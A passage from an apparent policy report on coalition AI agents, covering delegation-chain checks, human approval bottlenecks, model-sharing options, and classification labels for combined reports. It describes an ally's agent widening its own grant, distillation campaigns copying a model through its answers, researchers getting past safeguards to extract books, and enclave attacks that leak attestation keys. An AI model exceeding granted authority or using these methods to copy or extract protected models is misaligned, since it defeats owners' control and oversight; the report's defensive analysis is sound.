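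An ordinary program should make these comparisons, since a language model might accept a persuasive excuse. A security executive quoted in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) says "You can't expect the model to protect itself" and so recommends placing controls outside both the agent and the model.

### The delegation chain in the strait

Suppose the contact is moving again an hour after the first search, and C's orchestrator lets B's agent arrange another drone search directly with A's agent. The authority for this must start with Nation A, because only A's commander can lend A's drones. The comparison in *DelegateGuard*'s rule also works for sectors of sea, because an area is a set too, although the rule does not include geography.

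| Grant | From | To | Operations | Area | Expires (UTC) | Hand-offs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nation A's commander | Duty officer | Search, follow | Sectors 5 to 9, outside territorial waters | 12:00 | 3 |
| 2 | Duty officer | C's orchestrator | Search | Sectors 6 to 8, outside territorial waters | 06:00 | 2 |
| 3 | C's orchestrator | B's agent | Search | Sector 7, outside territorial waters | 05:30 | 1 |
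| 4 (attempted) | B's agent | A's agent | Search | Sectors 7 and 8, outside territorial waters | 05:30 | 0 |

B's agent added Sector 8 because the contact is drifting towards it. A's system now checks the chain of grants as *AgentCap* (2026) proposes, from the newest back to the first. At each step it checks whether the signature is genuine, whether the grant stays within the limits of its parent grant, and whether anyone has revoked it. Grant 4 has a genuine signature, but it covers Sectors 7 and 8 while grant 3 covers only Sector 7, so A's system refuses the search. *AgentCap* treats such a request as malformed.

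A system that checked only the first grant and the last signature would have launched the drone, because Sector 8 lies inside the area that A's commander lent to the staff. The area that the duty officer passed to C also includes Sector 8, so B's agent can still ask C's orchestrator for a wider grant, and C may issue one within seconds. But C may have left out Sector 8 for a reason that B's agent cannot see, such as a helicopter flying there.

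Suppose that C's orchestrator reissues grant 3 with Sector 8 included but omits "outside territorial waters". Leaving out a limit widens the permission, so this time grant 3 fails the comparison with grant 2. A's system should also apply A's own rules to the planned flight before take-off, in case the earlier checks are faulty. Only this final check can enforce a caveat too secret to appear in a grant.

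Governments also change their minds during an operation. If A's commander revokes grant 1 at 05:10, the later grants fail too, because *AgentCap* requires a fresh check, at the moment of use, that every grant in the chain is valid. But the system doing the check needs a connection to the list of revoked grants. If jamming has cut that connection, the expiry time is the only protection left, and the search could continue for another 20 minutes. Shorter grants would reduce this period, but legitimate searches would then stop whenever the connection fails.

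Someone has to send an order to stop a drone that is already in the air, because revoking a permission does not bring it back. Its operators need to decide in advance whether the drone will then circle, climb or fly home. A's officers must always be able to send that order. The duty officer needs at least the power to cancel the task, and there is a good case for letting more people stop a search than start one, since a search can usually be repeated.

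Agents that serve several countries are harder to stop. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme called VERA that revokes one link but preserves an agent's access as long as another independent authorisation remains. Suppose A and B also have a bilateral agreement that lets B request searches. Even if the duty officer cancelled everything the coalition had authorised, the drone might carry on under the bilateral agreement. Only A's officers could see both permissions and stop the flight.

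The narrowing rule also applies to each request separately. B's agent could ask for ten short searches of the same ship, one after another. Each would pass, but together they would amount to following the ship, and the duty officer never passed on to C the authority to do that. *Bounded Agents* (2026) identifies this weakness in existing methods, which do not restrict combinations of permitted operations or take account of what an agent has already done. Its scheme keeps a session history and sets a budget for the agent. A limit of two searches per ship per hour would stop B's agent at the third request.

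### Where the standards stand

These formal schemes are recent research proposals for civilian software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that they all preserve the chain, narrow permissions at each step, tie authority to a particular task and keep evidence for an audit. It calls this a design intuition shared by a few early sources, and notes that nobody has settled how to describe a task precisely enough for machines while keeping it understandable to users. Sectors and times are easy to describe this way, but a task such as "help the staff understand the traffic" is not.

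Established standards meet part of this need. OAuth 2.0, which many websites use when one service requests access to a user's account on another, has an extension called Token Exchange that can record a chain of parties acting for one another. *Bounded Agents* points out that recording the chain does not narrow the permissions passed along it. An agent may request a smaller permission for its helper, but the standard leaves it to others to compute and enforce the reduction at every step. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) adds that Token Exchange suits arrangements with a central authorisation server that agents can reach online. When a chain crosses from one organisation to another, their security systems also have to recognise each other's identities and carry the original authorisation across. Three allies would have to agree on whose server to use, or on how to verify one another's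 signatures without a central server.

NIST has been working on guidance since February, when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked industry how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. After receiving more than 600 responses, NIST finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens on 15 September (NIST, 2026) and published ten design tenets for agent identity on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets call for every agent to have its own accountable identity, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. They also require a record of actions that the agent cannot alter, and a separation between what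 an agent may do and what it decides to try.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not meet every tenet. It intends to publish a practice guide with worked examples after laboratory demonstrations, but Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, still described the demonstration project as planned in November. The scope also fits allied forces poorly, because Booth and colleagues concentrate on agents inside a single enterprise, where the owner has more control, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. An ally's agent is external, even if not exactly untrusted, and Nation C cannot inspect or configure it as a company would its own.

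### The time human approval takes

A valid chain of authority can let an agent act without asking anyone. Governments will still want an officer to decide on some tasks, and waiting for that decision can make a task impossible.

Suppose the drone has 90 seconds to photograph the ship's name before fog covers it, and each of the three nations requires approval from its own officer, who needs 40 seconds to decide. If the request goes from one officer to the next, the last approval arrives after 120 seconds, which is 30 seconds too late. If all three receive it together, they finish in 40 seconds and leave the drone 50 seconds to take the photograph. This works only if the officers start with the same information and none waits to hear what the others think.

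Parallel approval still depends on the slowest officer. If each officer independently has a 10% chance of being away or busy for the whole 90 seconds, all three will answer in only 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Requiring fewer approvals would help more than speeding up the requests. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a form of group delegation in which an action needs approval from a set number of parties, such as two out of three. This is quick, but it would let B and C outvote A on the use of A's own drone, which no government would accept. A better rule for the strait would require A's approval for the flight and involve B or C only if the task used their forces or information.

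The number of decisions matters as much as the speed of each one. An officer who needs 30 seconds per recommendation can review 120 an hour. If the agents produce 300 an hour, the officer can review only 40% of them. After one hour, 180 are waiting, and a new one would reach the officer an hour and a half later. Reviewing all of them would take three officers, or one officer who spends 12 seconds on each. NATO's aim of halving the time between information and decision will add to this load if faster agents send more recommendations.

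Governments can arrange approval in several ways, and each fails differently when officers are short of time. With approval in advance, an officer sets limits before the operation and the agent acts freely within them. *Overlaying Governance* gives the example of permission limited to a certain region. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for agents, which can reduce interruptions. The officer has to judge a whole class of cases before seeing any of them, so approval in advance suits drone searches better than orders to other ships.

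When an officer must approve each action, the officer sees the facts of the case and nothing happens until the officer answers. Under a right of veto, the agent announces what it intends to do, waits perhaps 30 seconds and proceeds unless someone objects. A veto seems like less work because the officer doesn't have to reply, but silence may mean that the officer agrees or that nobody has read the message. If 300 recommendations arrive in an hour and the officer can review only 120, the other 180 wait when approval is required but go ahead unread under a veto.

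Most forces would probably need a mixture of advance limits, individual approval and vetoes. If advance limits covered 240 of the 300 recommendations, the officer could review the other 60 in half an hour and have time left for the harder cases. The order for a fishing boat to stop should be one of those 60. A veto makes sense where delay is dangerous and the action is easy to reverse, provided the display shows staff which announcements nobody has opened.

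American civilian agencies are having the same argument. At a conference in October, a customs official said that a human must always be in the loop, while an Agriculture Department official doubted that his agency had enough staff to involve a person at every step. According to MeriTalk, the Agriculture official preferred to restrict what agents can do, monitor them continuously and have them report back.

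### When approval becomes routine

Even an officer with enough time may stop looking closely at an agent's requests. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which an agent asks so often that its user clicks "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this with a known attack in which intruders send someone repeated login prompts until the person approves one. Consent fatigue also makes the records misleading, because the log will contain a human approval for every action even though nobody considered them.

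NIST bases its argument on experience with passwords and login prompts, and the post gives no measurements of how quickly people who supervise agents reach this state. Research on military agents has not supplied those measurements either. Richard and colleagues conclude that an operator's presence alone is not oversight, because agents that are opaque, change with use and delegate to one another make it harder for the operator to understand what is happening. However, they left human supervision out of their detailed assessment because it requires studies with human subjects. They add that operators can learn how far to rely on a system only after someone has established how well it normally performs.

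An alliance could collect some evidence itself by mixing recommendations it knows to be wrong with real ones during exercises and counting how many of the wrong ones the officers reject. If the rejection rate fell towards the end of a watch, the staff would have grounds to shorten watches or let agents do more without asking.

### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

Rapid human approval was dangerous before AI agents existed. On 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot system was automated and followed fixed rules, but its crew made the decision to fire. The Ministry of Defence lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery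 was working apart from its headquarters.

The battery sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground staff had checked the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches. The battery could send the encrypted form of the challenge but had not loaded the codes for a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used.

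The classification rules then treated the missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq, which made them so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

The crew also had few ways to discover the mistake. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them identify the aircraft as friendly.

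The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. If they had held fire, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The inquiry does not rank these causes and lists others, including a return route planned without regard to the battery's position.

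The crew complied with the rules of engagement, so a check of their authority would have found nothing wrong. A human made the decision, as required, but the crew had only a symbol on a screen and a missing reply to go on. Similarly, a delegation chain for agents can show that an officer was entitled to approve an action, but not that the officer had enough information or time to judge it.

Like an agent's credential, IFF lets a machine answer a challenge and can fail for innocent reasons. If B's agent presents an expired credential, A's agent should refuse its request, but neither agent should treat a failed check as evidence that the other is an enemy. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended a challenge and reply between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The agents in the strait could similarly exchange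 a signed test message at the start of each watch and alert officers on both sides if it fails.

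## Choosing how much of a secret model to share

A valid delegation chain shows that C's orchestrator is allowed to request a search, but not how much the staff should trust the answer. To judge that, they need to know something about Nation A's agent, but Nation A would prefer to tell them very little. It especially doesn't want Nation B to learn what its drones cannot detect. A spy in B's headquarters could pass that knowledge to an enemy navy, and B itself may be a less friendly neighbour in ten years.

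### Seven degrees of disclosure

Nation A has options between revealing nothing about its model and handing it over. The table lists the main possibilities, starting with the least disclosure.

| What A shares | What partners can then do | What it gives away | Can A withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | Add A's sightings to the common picture | What the agent finds and, over time, what it misses | A can stop sending, but partners keep earlier results |
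| Description of abilities and limits | Choose suitable tasks and know when a result is unreliable | The outline of the weak points | No, though it goes out of date |
| Test results | Decide how far to rely on the agent in particular conditions | Error rates, and the conditions that cause errors | No, though they go out of date |
| Query access | Try the agent on their own cases | Its behaviour on anything they ask, and material for an imitation | Yes, but partners keep the answers |
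| Sealed copy on a partner's site | Use the model without a link to A, on data they will not send abroad | The same as query access, plus the weights if the seal fails | Yes, while the seal holds |
| Weights | Run, inspect and retrain the model without A | The model, some of A's methods and possibly some training data | No |
| Training data and methods | Build new models and trace errors to their origin | A's sources and the know-how behind its future models | No |

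Results alone are enough for much of the daily work. A frigate can use another ship's Link 16 track without seeing the radar echoes behind it, and C's orchestrator can put a sighting on the map without knowing which model produced it. But results alone don't let the staff judge how far to trust a report of "nothing found". A short description of the agent's limits would help, for instance that it is unreliable for boats under 12 metres. Test results are more precise, and might show that the agent finds 96% of merchant ships in daylight but only 40% of small wooden boats in rain. Those figures would help the staff weigh the agent's reports, but a smuggler who obtained them could use them to choose when to sail.

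With query access, C can send its own pictures to A's agent and get answers back. A can log every question and cut the connection within seconds, but C gets no answers when the link is down. A sealed copy runs on the computer of the partner, which can use it but not open it. The copy works without a link, and B can use it on pictures that B refuses to send abroad. Armed forces also have reasons to want commercial models inside their own networks. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon had signed up several model companies to work on its classified networks, to avoid depending on any one of them. Models hosted this way may or may not be sealed, and in the strait the host would be a foreign government.

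With the weights, B could retrain the model or remove its built-in restrictions, and could search it for weak points without A noticing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that drew on 20 specialists, points out that stolen weights give immediate use of one model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. A method may be worth more than any single set of weights, but only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. It is also harder to guard, because weights can stay on a few secured servers while a method also exists in documents and in people's heads, and some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to leak in a casual conversation.

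The table is ordered by how much of the model is shared, but sharing more does not always do more harm. Given what A fears, one page of detailed test results could do more damage than a sealed copy that answers 50 questions a day.

### What the AUKUS partners exchanged

The best-documented military case of sharing models comes from AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its first "pillar" is a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and its second covers other advanced technology, including AI.

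The partners held their first AI trial in April 2023 at Upavon in southern England, with more than 70 military and civilian staff and contractors. British and Australian drones searched for tanks and other vehicles. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) reports that the three countries developed models together, exchanged them, retrained them while the drones were in the air and passed on versions that recognised new targets. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) adds that they used the models on one another's drones. According to Powell's *New global frictions drive push to AI world*, Robert Hunjet, who led the Australian side, said the teams had also shared data and could quickly produce models that detected objects they had been unable to detect before.

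In the table's terms, the partners shared training data and at least a working copy of each model. The official accounts do not establish whether the recipients could open and alter every copy, and they give no detection rates. The three countries had built these models together for the purpose, and a joint model is much easier to share than one that a country developed alone and depends on in war. Even so, all three partners learned from the retraining which vehicles the earlier version had missed.

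Later trials continued this approach. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes a US-led exercise in 2024 in which drones from each nation flew in the same airspace while a joint team retrained models and loaded them onto the aircraft. An American official told the Australian Department of Defence (2024) that the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its systems only on US operational data. The same official spoke of a system to "federate AI capabilities across the coalition", but this does not show that the partners used federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay in different places.

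The partners have also shared software for finding submarines. In December 2023 the UK government reported that British algorithms had processed data aboard US patrol aircraft for the first time. During an exercise in 2025, an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft used jointly developed algorithms to analyse data from the three nations' sonobuoys, floating listening devices that aircraft drop into the sea. The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) reports that the partners had tested new versions of these algorithms against each other at a US Navy exercise in March 2025, so each country presumably saw how the others' versions performed.

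Official descriptions of the work in 2026 focus more on data and control. In a March trial in England, a shared command hub let the partners exchange mission data and sensor information in near real time, according to the Australian Department of Defence. In the autumn, an exercise at San Diego tested how crewed and uncrewed vessels from the three countries work together. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* quotes a Royal Navy captain on "common control solutions" for different autonomous systems and does not mention any exchange of models. The partners may still have exchanged models, since press releases omit a lot.

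None of this shows that the shared models are in regular service. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, warns that successful experiments do not by themselves deliver capabilities to military users. It recommends judging the programme by how well it meets agreed requirements and how long it takes to first field a capability after the need is agreed, rather than by the number of demonstrations.

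### Whether working together requires the model

The British release on the first trial and the US Department of War's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* contain the same claim, that by sharing AI and the data behind it, the three forces could "ensure interoperability". Taken as a general rule, the claim is wrong in two ways.

Forces can work together without sharing a model. In October 2024, operators in the United States and Australia controlled AUKUS vehicles off each other's coasts. They needed a common way to send commands and receive data, but the Australian account mentions no exchange of models. Sharing a model is also not enough for forces to work together. If A gave B its weights, B's agent could still interpret "confirm the vessel" differently from C's, or lack permission to fly in Sector 8. A's and B's copies would also have the same blind spots, so agreement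 between them would be weaker evidence than it appeared.

How much A needs to disclose depends on the kind of cooperation.

A hand-off needs results and a description of limits. To avoid the mistake over the tanker, C's staff needed to know the maximum height from which the drone's camera can read a ship's name, which A can state in one line, but not how A's model recognises ships.

For a safety check, test results may be enough if C trusts whoever ran the tests. Otherwise C needs at least query access to the version of the agent that A will use, so that C can choose its own test cases. Testers may want to see more than the agent's answers, because an agent that answers well in a test could still behave differently elsewhere.

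For joint retraining, either B must send its data to A or A must send its model to B. If B hands over its pictures of local boats, A can retrain its model at home without disclosing anything about how the model works. A's request may still reveal a weakness, however. If A asks for 5,000 pictures of small wooden boats in rain, its model has probably had trouble with them. A could hide the real need by asking for pictures of all kinds of vessel, but this would mean more work for B.

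If B will not release its pictures, A has to send a copy of the model. A sealed copy could be trained on B's computer if the hardware is powerful enough and B trusts the software not to send the pictures back to A. Alternatively, the partners could build a separate joint model whose weights they all hold, much as the AUKUS partners appear to have done. A can therefore take part in joint retraining without giving anyone the weights of its own secret model.

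### Copying a model through its answers

If a country lets a partner query a model without sharing its weights, the partner can still learn a lot from the answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model to reproduce a stronger model's answers to many questions. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of doing it to Anthropic's model Claude without permission. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

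A single question from these campaigns could look harmless, but Anthropic recognised the pattern because coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar questions about a few valuable abilities. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed this traffic with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Just Security reports that OpenAI separately complained about DeepSeek to a congressional committee. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic does not measure how much the imitations gained.

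An ally is easier to supervise than an anonymous customer, because A knows who holds each credential and can set a quota. At 200 questions a day, B would need more than two years to reach even DeepSeek's 150,000. But B could probably imitate a ship detector with far fewer examples, because the detector has only one ability while Claude has a very wide range. Finding a weak point would take fewer still. B's engineers could darken one picture of a boat in steps and see when A's agent stops reporting a boat.

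Longer answers reveal more about the model that produced them. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is richer training material than the answer alone. C's staff want reasons and confidence figures from A's agent to help them judge its reports. A could include these details with real sightings, where the staff need them, and return only a short answer to test questions.

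### Repeating the training data

Query access can also expose a model's training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested this on four commercial models. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word and kept asking for more. Two complied at once. The other two refused until the researchers got past their safeguards with a simple method other researchers had published.

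The researchers recovered nearly the complete text of several books from one model, but most attempts on the study's eleven copyrighted books produced a tenth of the text or less. They warned the companies in September 2025 and found three months later that the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

A military report would probably be harder to recover than a famous novel, because the novel is copied and quoted all over the internet and a model may have seen the same passages many times. The researchers also needed the real opening of each book. This requirement would protect military reports less, because they often begin with a standard heading that an ally would know.

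Nation A's ship detector only labels pictures, so it cannot reproduce a report, but its errors still reveal something about its training. If it recognises every type of patrol boat except one, B may infer that A has few good pictures of that type.

### Why the weights may themselves be secret

If a model can repeat what it learned, sharing its weights may amount to sharing part of its training data. This matters more now that governments want to train models on secrets. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan, reported in March, to train copies of commercial models on classified data in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would still own the data. Before this plan, models on classified networks could read secret documents but did not learn from them.

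If a model only reads a document, the document stays in a database, where officials can restrict access to it or delete it. Training on the document changes the model's weights, and deleting the file does not reverse that. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared across the Defense Department could reveal information to staff without the right clearance, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Letting a foreign partner query the model would create the same risk.

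American rules give some support for treating such weights as secret. The regulations for defence contractors in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, require anyone who creates a new document from classified sources to carry over the sources' classification markings. If there are several sources, the new document takes the longest period of secrecy among them. By analogy, a model trained on a million public pictures and one top-secret report would also be top secret.

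Officials have not clearly settled whether the analogy holds. On 30 March, the office that oversees classification in the US government issued a notice on AI that does not mention weights (ISOO, 2026). The notice confirms that the ordinary rules for classified information apply when agencies use AI, and forbids staff to enter such information into systems not accredited for it.

Applying the rule strictly could prevent governments from sharing almost any military model, even those that could never reproduce a secret. A government could instead try to extract secrets from a model and classify it by the result. But a failed attempt does not prove that a better one would also fail, and in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments success depended heavily on the settings.

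Planning for sharing before training begins is safer. Nation A could train one version of its model only on material it is willing to release, and let its own staff connect that version to a secret database when they use it. Partners could then receive the model without the database. The shared version might perform worse, and A would have to keep a reliable list of what it was trained on. If A trained the model on another ally's secrets, it would probably need that ally's consent to share the weights, just as it would to share a report containing those secrets.

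### Sealed hardware

Nation A can use technical means to let a partner use a model without being able to take it. The most practical for a large model is a protected area inside a processor, known as a trusted execution environment or secure enclave. In the strait, it would work as follows:

1. A encrypts the weights and sends the file to B's computer, but keeps the key.
2. The processor in B's computer starts the model's software in the protected area and encrypts the memory it uses.
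3. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that A can trace to the chipmaker. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. A's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If both are correct, it sends the key to the protected area over an encrypted connection.
5. B's staff send questions and get answers, while the processor keeps even the computer's administrator from reading the weights.

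A can make the key expire every day and renew it as long as relations are good. A ship out of contact for two days would then lose the model, so A has to decide how long a break to allow. The protected area also slows the model somewhat and ties both countries to a few chipmakers. An attestation shows that the machine ran the code the customer wanted (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*), but not that the code gives correct answers.

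Researchers broke this protection several times in 2025. A team at KU Leuven in Belgium extracted sensitive data from protected servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros. In October an American team published TEE.fail, an attack that works against newer equipment and uses hardware that costs under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. Both attacks require physical access to the computer, and TEE.fail also requires control of its operating system.

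TEE.fail was especially serious because the researchers obtained some of the secret keys that sign attestations. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they took the keys from fully updated machines with trusted status, and showed that the stolen keys also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI processors. With such a key, B could make an ordinary computer pass for a sealed one. A's server would accept the signature as genuine and send B the key that decrypts the weights.

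Intel and AMD issued software fixes for an attack the Leuven team published in 2024, but the team says its 2025 attack shows that the underlying hardware design is still vulnerable. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the newer research applies to several recent generations of its server processors. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix TEE.fail, because they do not design these protections to withstand physical attacks.

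A company that rents a protected server can often accept this because the cloud provider guards the building. In the strait, B owns the building, and A wants to protect the weights from B. A would also need physical protection, such as a locked and alarmed cabinet that its own staff inspect, or a room in the joint headquarters that no one enters alone. On a patrol boat that an enemy might capture, A should assume the seal will eventually fail.

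### Federated learning

Federated learning lets several countries train a common model while each keeps its data at home. Every country receives the same starting weights and trains them on its own pictures for a while. It then sends the changed weights to a coordinator, who averages them and distributes the result for another round. Countries with more data usually count for more in the average:

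new weight = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here n is the number of pictures a country used and w is the value it obtained for one weight. Suppose A used 6,000 pictures and obtained 0.50, B used 3,000 and obtained 0.20, and C used 1,000 and obtained 0.10. The new value is (3,000 + 600 + 100) / 10,000, or 0.37. The coordinator repeats this for every weight in the model.

The technique protects the data much better than the model, because every participant holds the common weights. It would suit a joint boat detector but would not help A keep its own model secret. Data can still leak, since the changes a country sends back depend on its pictures, and someone who sees those changes can sometimes reconstruct part of the pictures. The countries can combine their changes in encrypted form so that the coordinator sees only the total, but this makes it harder to notice if one country is sending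 changes that damage the model, by mistake or on purpose.

The speed of communications links limits the size of the model that countries can share. A detector with 100 million weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes, and sending it once over a link of one megabit per second takes about 27 minutes. A language model with 70 billion weights would take about 13 days over the same link, and training normally needs many rounds. Countries can shorten the transfers by exchanging changes to only a small part of the model, or by training at bases with fast connections.

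### Computing on encrypted or divided data

Other techniques let a computer work on data it cannot read. With homomorphic encryption, B encrypts a picture and sends it to A. A's computer runs the model on the encrypted picture and produces an encrypted answer that only B can decrypt. This keeps the picture hidden from A and the model's weights hidden from B.

The countries can also split each number into random parts. To hide the number 42, B could give 65 to one computer and 77 to another. The parts add up to 142, and the computers ignore the hundreds, which leaves 42. Either part alone reveals nothing about the number. To add two hidden numbers, each computer just adds its own parts. To multiply them, the computers have to exchange messages, and a model performs an enormous number of multiplications. If the owners of the two computers combine their parts, they can recover the hidden numbers.

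These methods do not depend on a sealed processor, so the attacks of 2025 do not affect them, but they need a lot of computing or communication. Homomorphic encryption often makes a calculation a thousand times slower or worse, so a check that takes a tenth of a second would take 100 seconds or more. That rules it out for live drone video and for most uses of large language models. It is more realistic for small, well-defined questions. For example, A and B could find out which ships appear on both their secret watch lists without showing each other the rest.

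Encryption also does not stop B from learning about A's model from its answers. B could send a thousand encrypted pictures of boats, decrypt the answers and learn where the model fails. Encryption would make this harder for A to notice, because A could not see the pictures. A sealed copy with no link to A has the same weakness unless its software limits how many pictures B can submit.

### What Nation A should share

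Nation A cannot completely hide its agent's blind spot, even if it shares only results. Suppose the agent finds 90% of steel ships but only 20% of small wooden boats. Nation B has coastal radar and patrol boats, so it sometimes knows that a wooden boat was in a sector where A's agent reported nothing. If the agent misses eight out of ten such boats, B can be almost certain that this is not chance, because an agent that found 90% of wooden boats would miss at least eight out of ten less than one time in a million.

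A can slow this by sending its results only to C's orchestrator, which would pass on a combined picture without naming the source of each report. B would then find it harder to compare A's results with its own. But B would also find it harder to discover that two reports came from the same mistaken sighting, so protecting A's secret would make everyone's picture somewhat less accurate.

Describing the weakness to partners in deliberately vague terms works better. Suppose that the agent fails on wooden boats under seven metres when it rains. A could tell partners not to rely on "nothing found" for any boat under 12 metres, or for any boat in bad weather. This warning covers the real weakness without revealing its exact limits or cause. C then knows when to send a patrol boat to check, and its sailors' safety depends on knowing this. C will send some patrols unnecessarily, because the agent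 does find many of the boats that the warning covers.

For the safety check, A could let C's testers send a limited number of pictures under supervision and give B only the overall verdict. If B objects that it also relies on the drones, A could offer B's officers a place on the test team, on condition that the detailed scores stay in the test room. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the officers could remember what they saw.

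A has little reason to place a sealed copy of its model in B's headquarters while the link works. If jamming often cuts the link, a copy in the joint headquarters under A's guard would be a reasonable compromise. A should keep the model's weights and methods to itself, since B does not need them in the strait.

Better detection of wooden boats would help more than any of these precautions, and B probably has the best pictures of local boats. The three countries could train a separate detector for all kinds of small craft, using federated learning if B will not release its pictures. B would hold that detector's weights and could find out what it fails to detect, but would learn little about A's cameras or A's own model. A could also run the joint detector alongside its own. Fewer boats would then be missed, so B would have less evidence of what A's model fails to detect.

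## Passing information between different secrecy rules

Nation A can keep its model at home, but its agent's reports are of little use unless they reach the other two nations. Each report comes with rules about who may read it, and the three governments wrote those rules separately. Officers have long applied such rules by reading a document, checking its markings and deciding where it may go. This is much harder when an agent has read 40 documents and writes a new one every minute.

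### Levels, releasability and originator control

A classification level indicates how much harm disclosure would do. NATO uses four levels, from lowest to highest: Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Cosmic Top Secret. Its members also have national levels, which do not always match exactly. To read a document, a person needs clearance for its level and a reason to know its contents.

A releasability marking lists the countries that may receive the information. An American report marked "REL TO USA, AUS, GBR" may go to Australia and Britain. *ICPG 710.2/403.5*, a rule from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies (ODNI), prohibits release "in any form" to foreign bodies not on the list unless the agency that produced the information consents first. On a plain reading, this covers an AI agent's summary as well as a copy. The list does not depend on the classification level,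 so a Secret report may be open to all 32 NATO members and a Restricted one to a single ally.

Under originator control, the supplier of the information must agree before anyone passes it on. If an American report is marked both for originator control and for release to listed countries, those countries may receive it at the first distribution, but sending it any further requires new permission. ODNI's *ICPG 710.1* includes cases in which a foreign partner demanded originator control as a condition of sharing. It also directs American officials to seek less use of the marking in future negotiations.

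These controls still apply within an alliance. According to DoD's *NATO Security Briefing II*, national material may not enter the NATO system without the originator's prior written consent. When the United States releases a document to NATO, only the released copies get a NATO marking, and the rest stay under American rules. Different rules can therefore apply to two copies of the same text, and an agent that finds both must track which one it used.

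### Why agents strain the rules

An analyst who summarises three reports can usually tell a release officer which report each sentence came from. But a language model processes all its inputs together, and nobody can reliably trace a sentence back to one of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem. For now, the only safe assumption is that everything the model writes carries the restrictions of everything it read.

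The problem can also arise later if an agent has memory. An agent that read B's secret radar track on Monday may draw on it when it answers A's question on Thursday. If it stored only a summary, the summary may lack the track's secrecy marking.

Release officers would also face a backlog, like officers who approve agents' actions one by one. If C's orchestrator sends a revised picture to three recipients every minute, and an officer takes five minutes to compare each recipient's picture with its sources, C would need 15 officers on duty at all times.

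### Calculating who may read a combined report

Computer scientists have a formal method for this, called information-flow control. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning described its basis in 1976. Every piece of data carries a label, and the system calculates the label of each result from the labels of its inputs. The labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a "join", which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. For classification levels, the join is simply the higher one, so Secret combined with Restricted gives Secret. For lists of readers, the join is the intersection:

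readers(combined) = readers(1) ∩ readers(2) ∩ readers(3)

The symbol ∩ keeps only the names that appear on every list. In the strait, C's orchestrator might combine three items about the silent ship:

| Item | Owner | Level | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone photograph | A | Restricted | A, B, C |
| Radar track | B | Secret | B, C |
| Note from an informant in the port | C | Secret | A, C |
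| Combined report | A, B and C | Secret | C |

Only C is on all three lists, so only C may read the report. A and B both contributed to it but cannot see it. The duty officer could not show it to the whole multinational staff.

The duty officer cannot tell from the last line of the table whom to ask for permission. The decentralised label model, which Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov introduced in 1997 for parties with no common authority, keeps that information. Each owner's list stays attached to the data separately, and only that owner can add names to it. A is missing only from B's list and B only from C's, so A needs only B's consent to read the report, and B needs only C's.

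### How repeated mixing closes the circle

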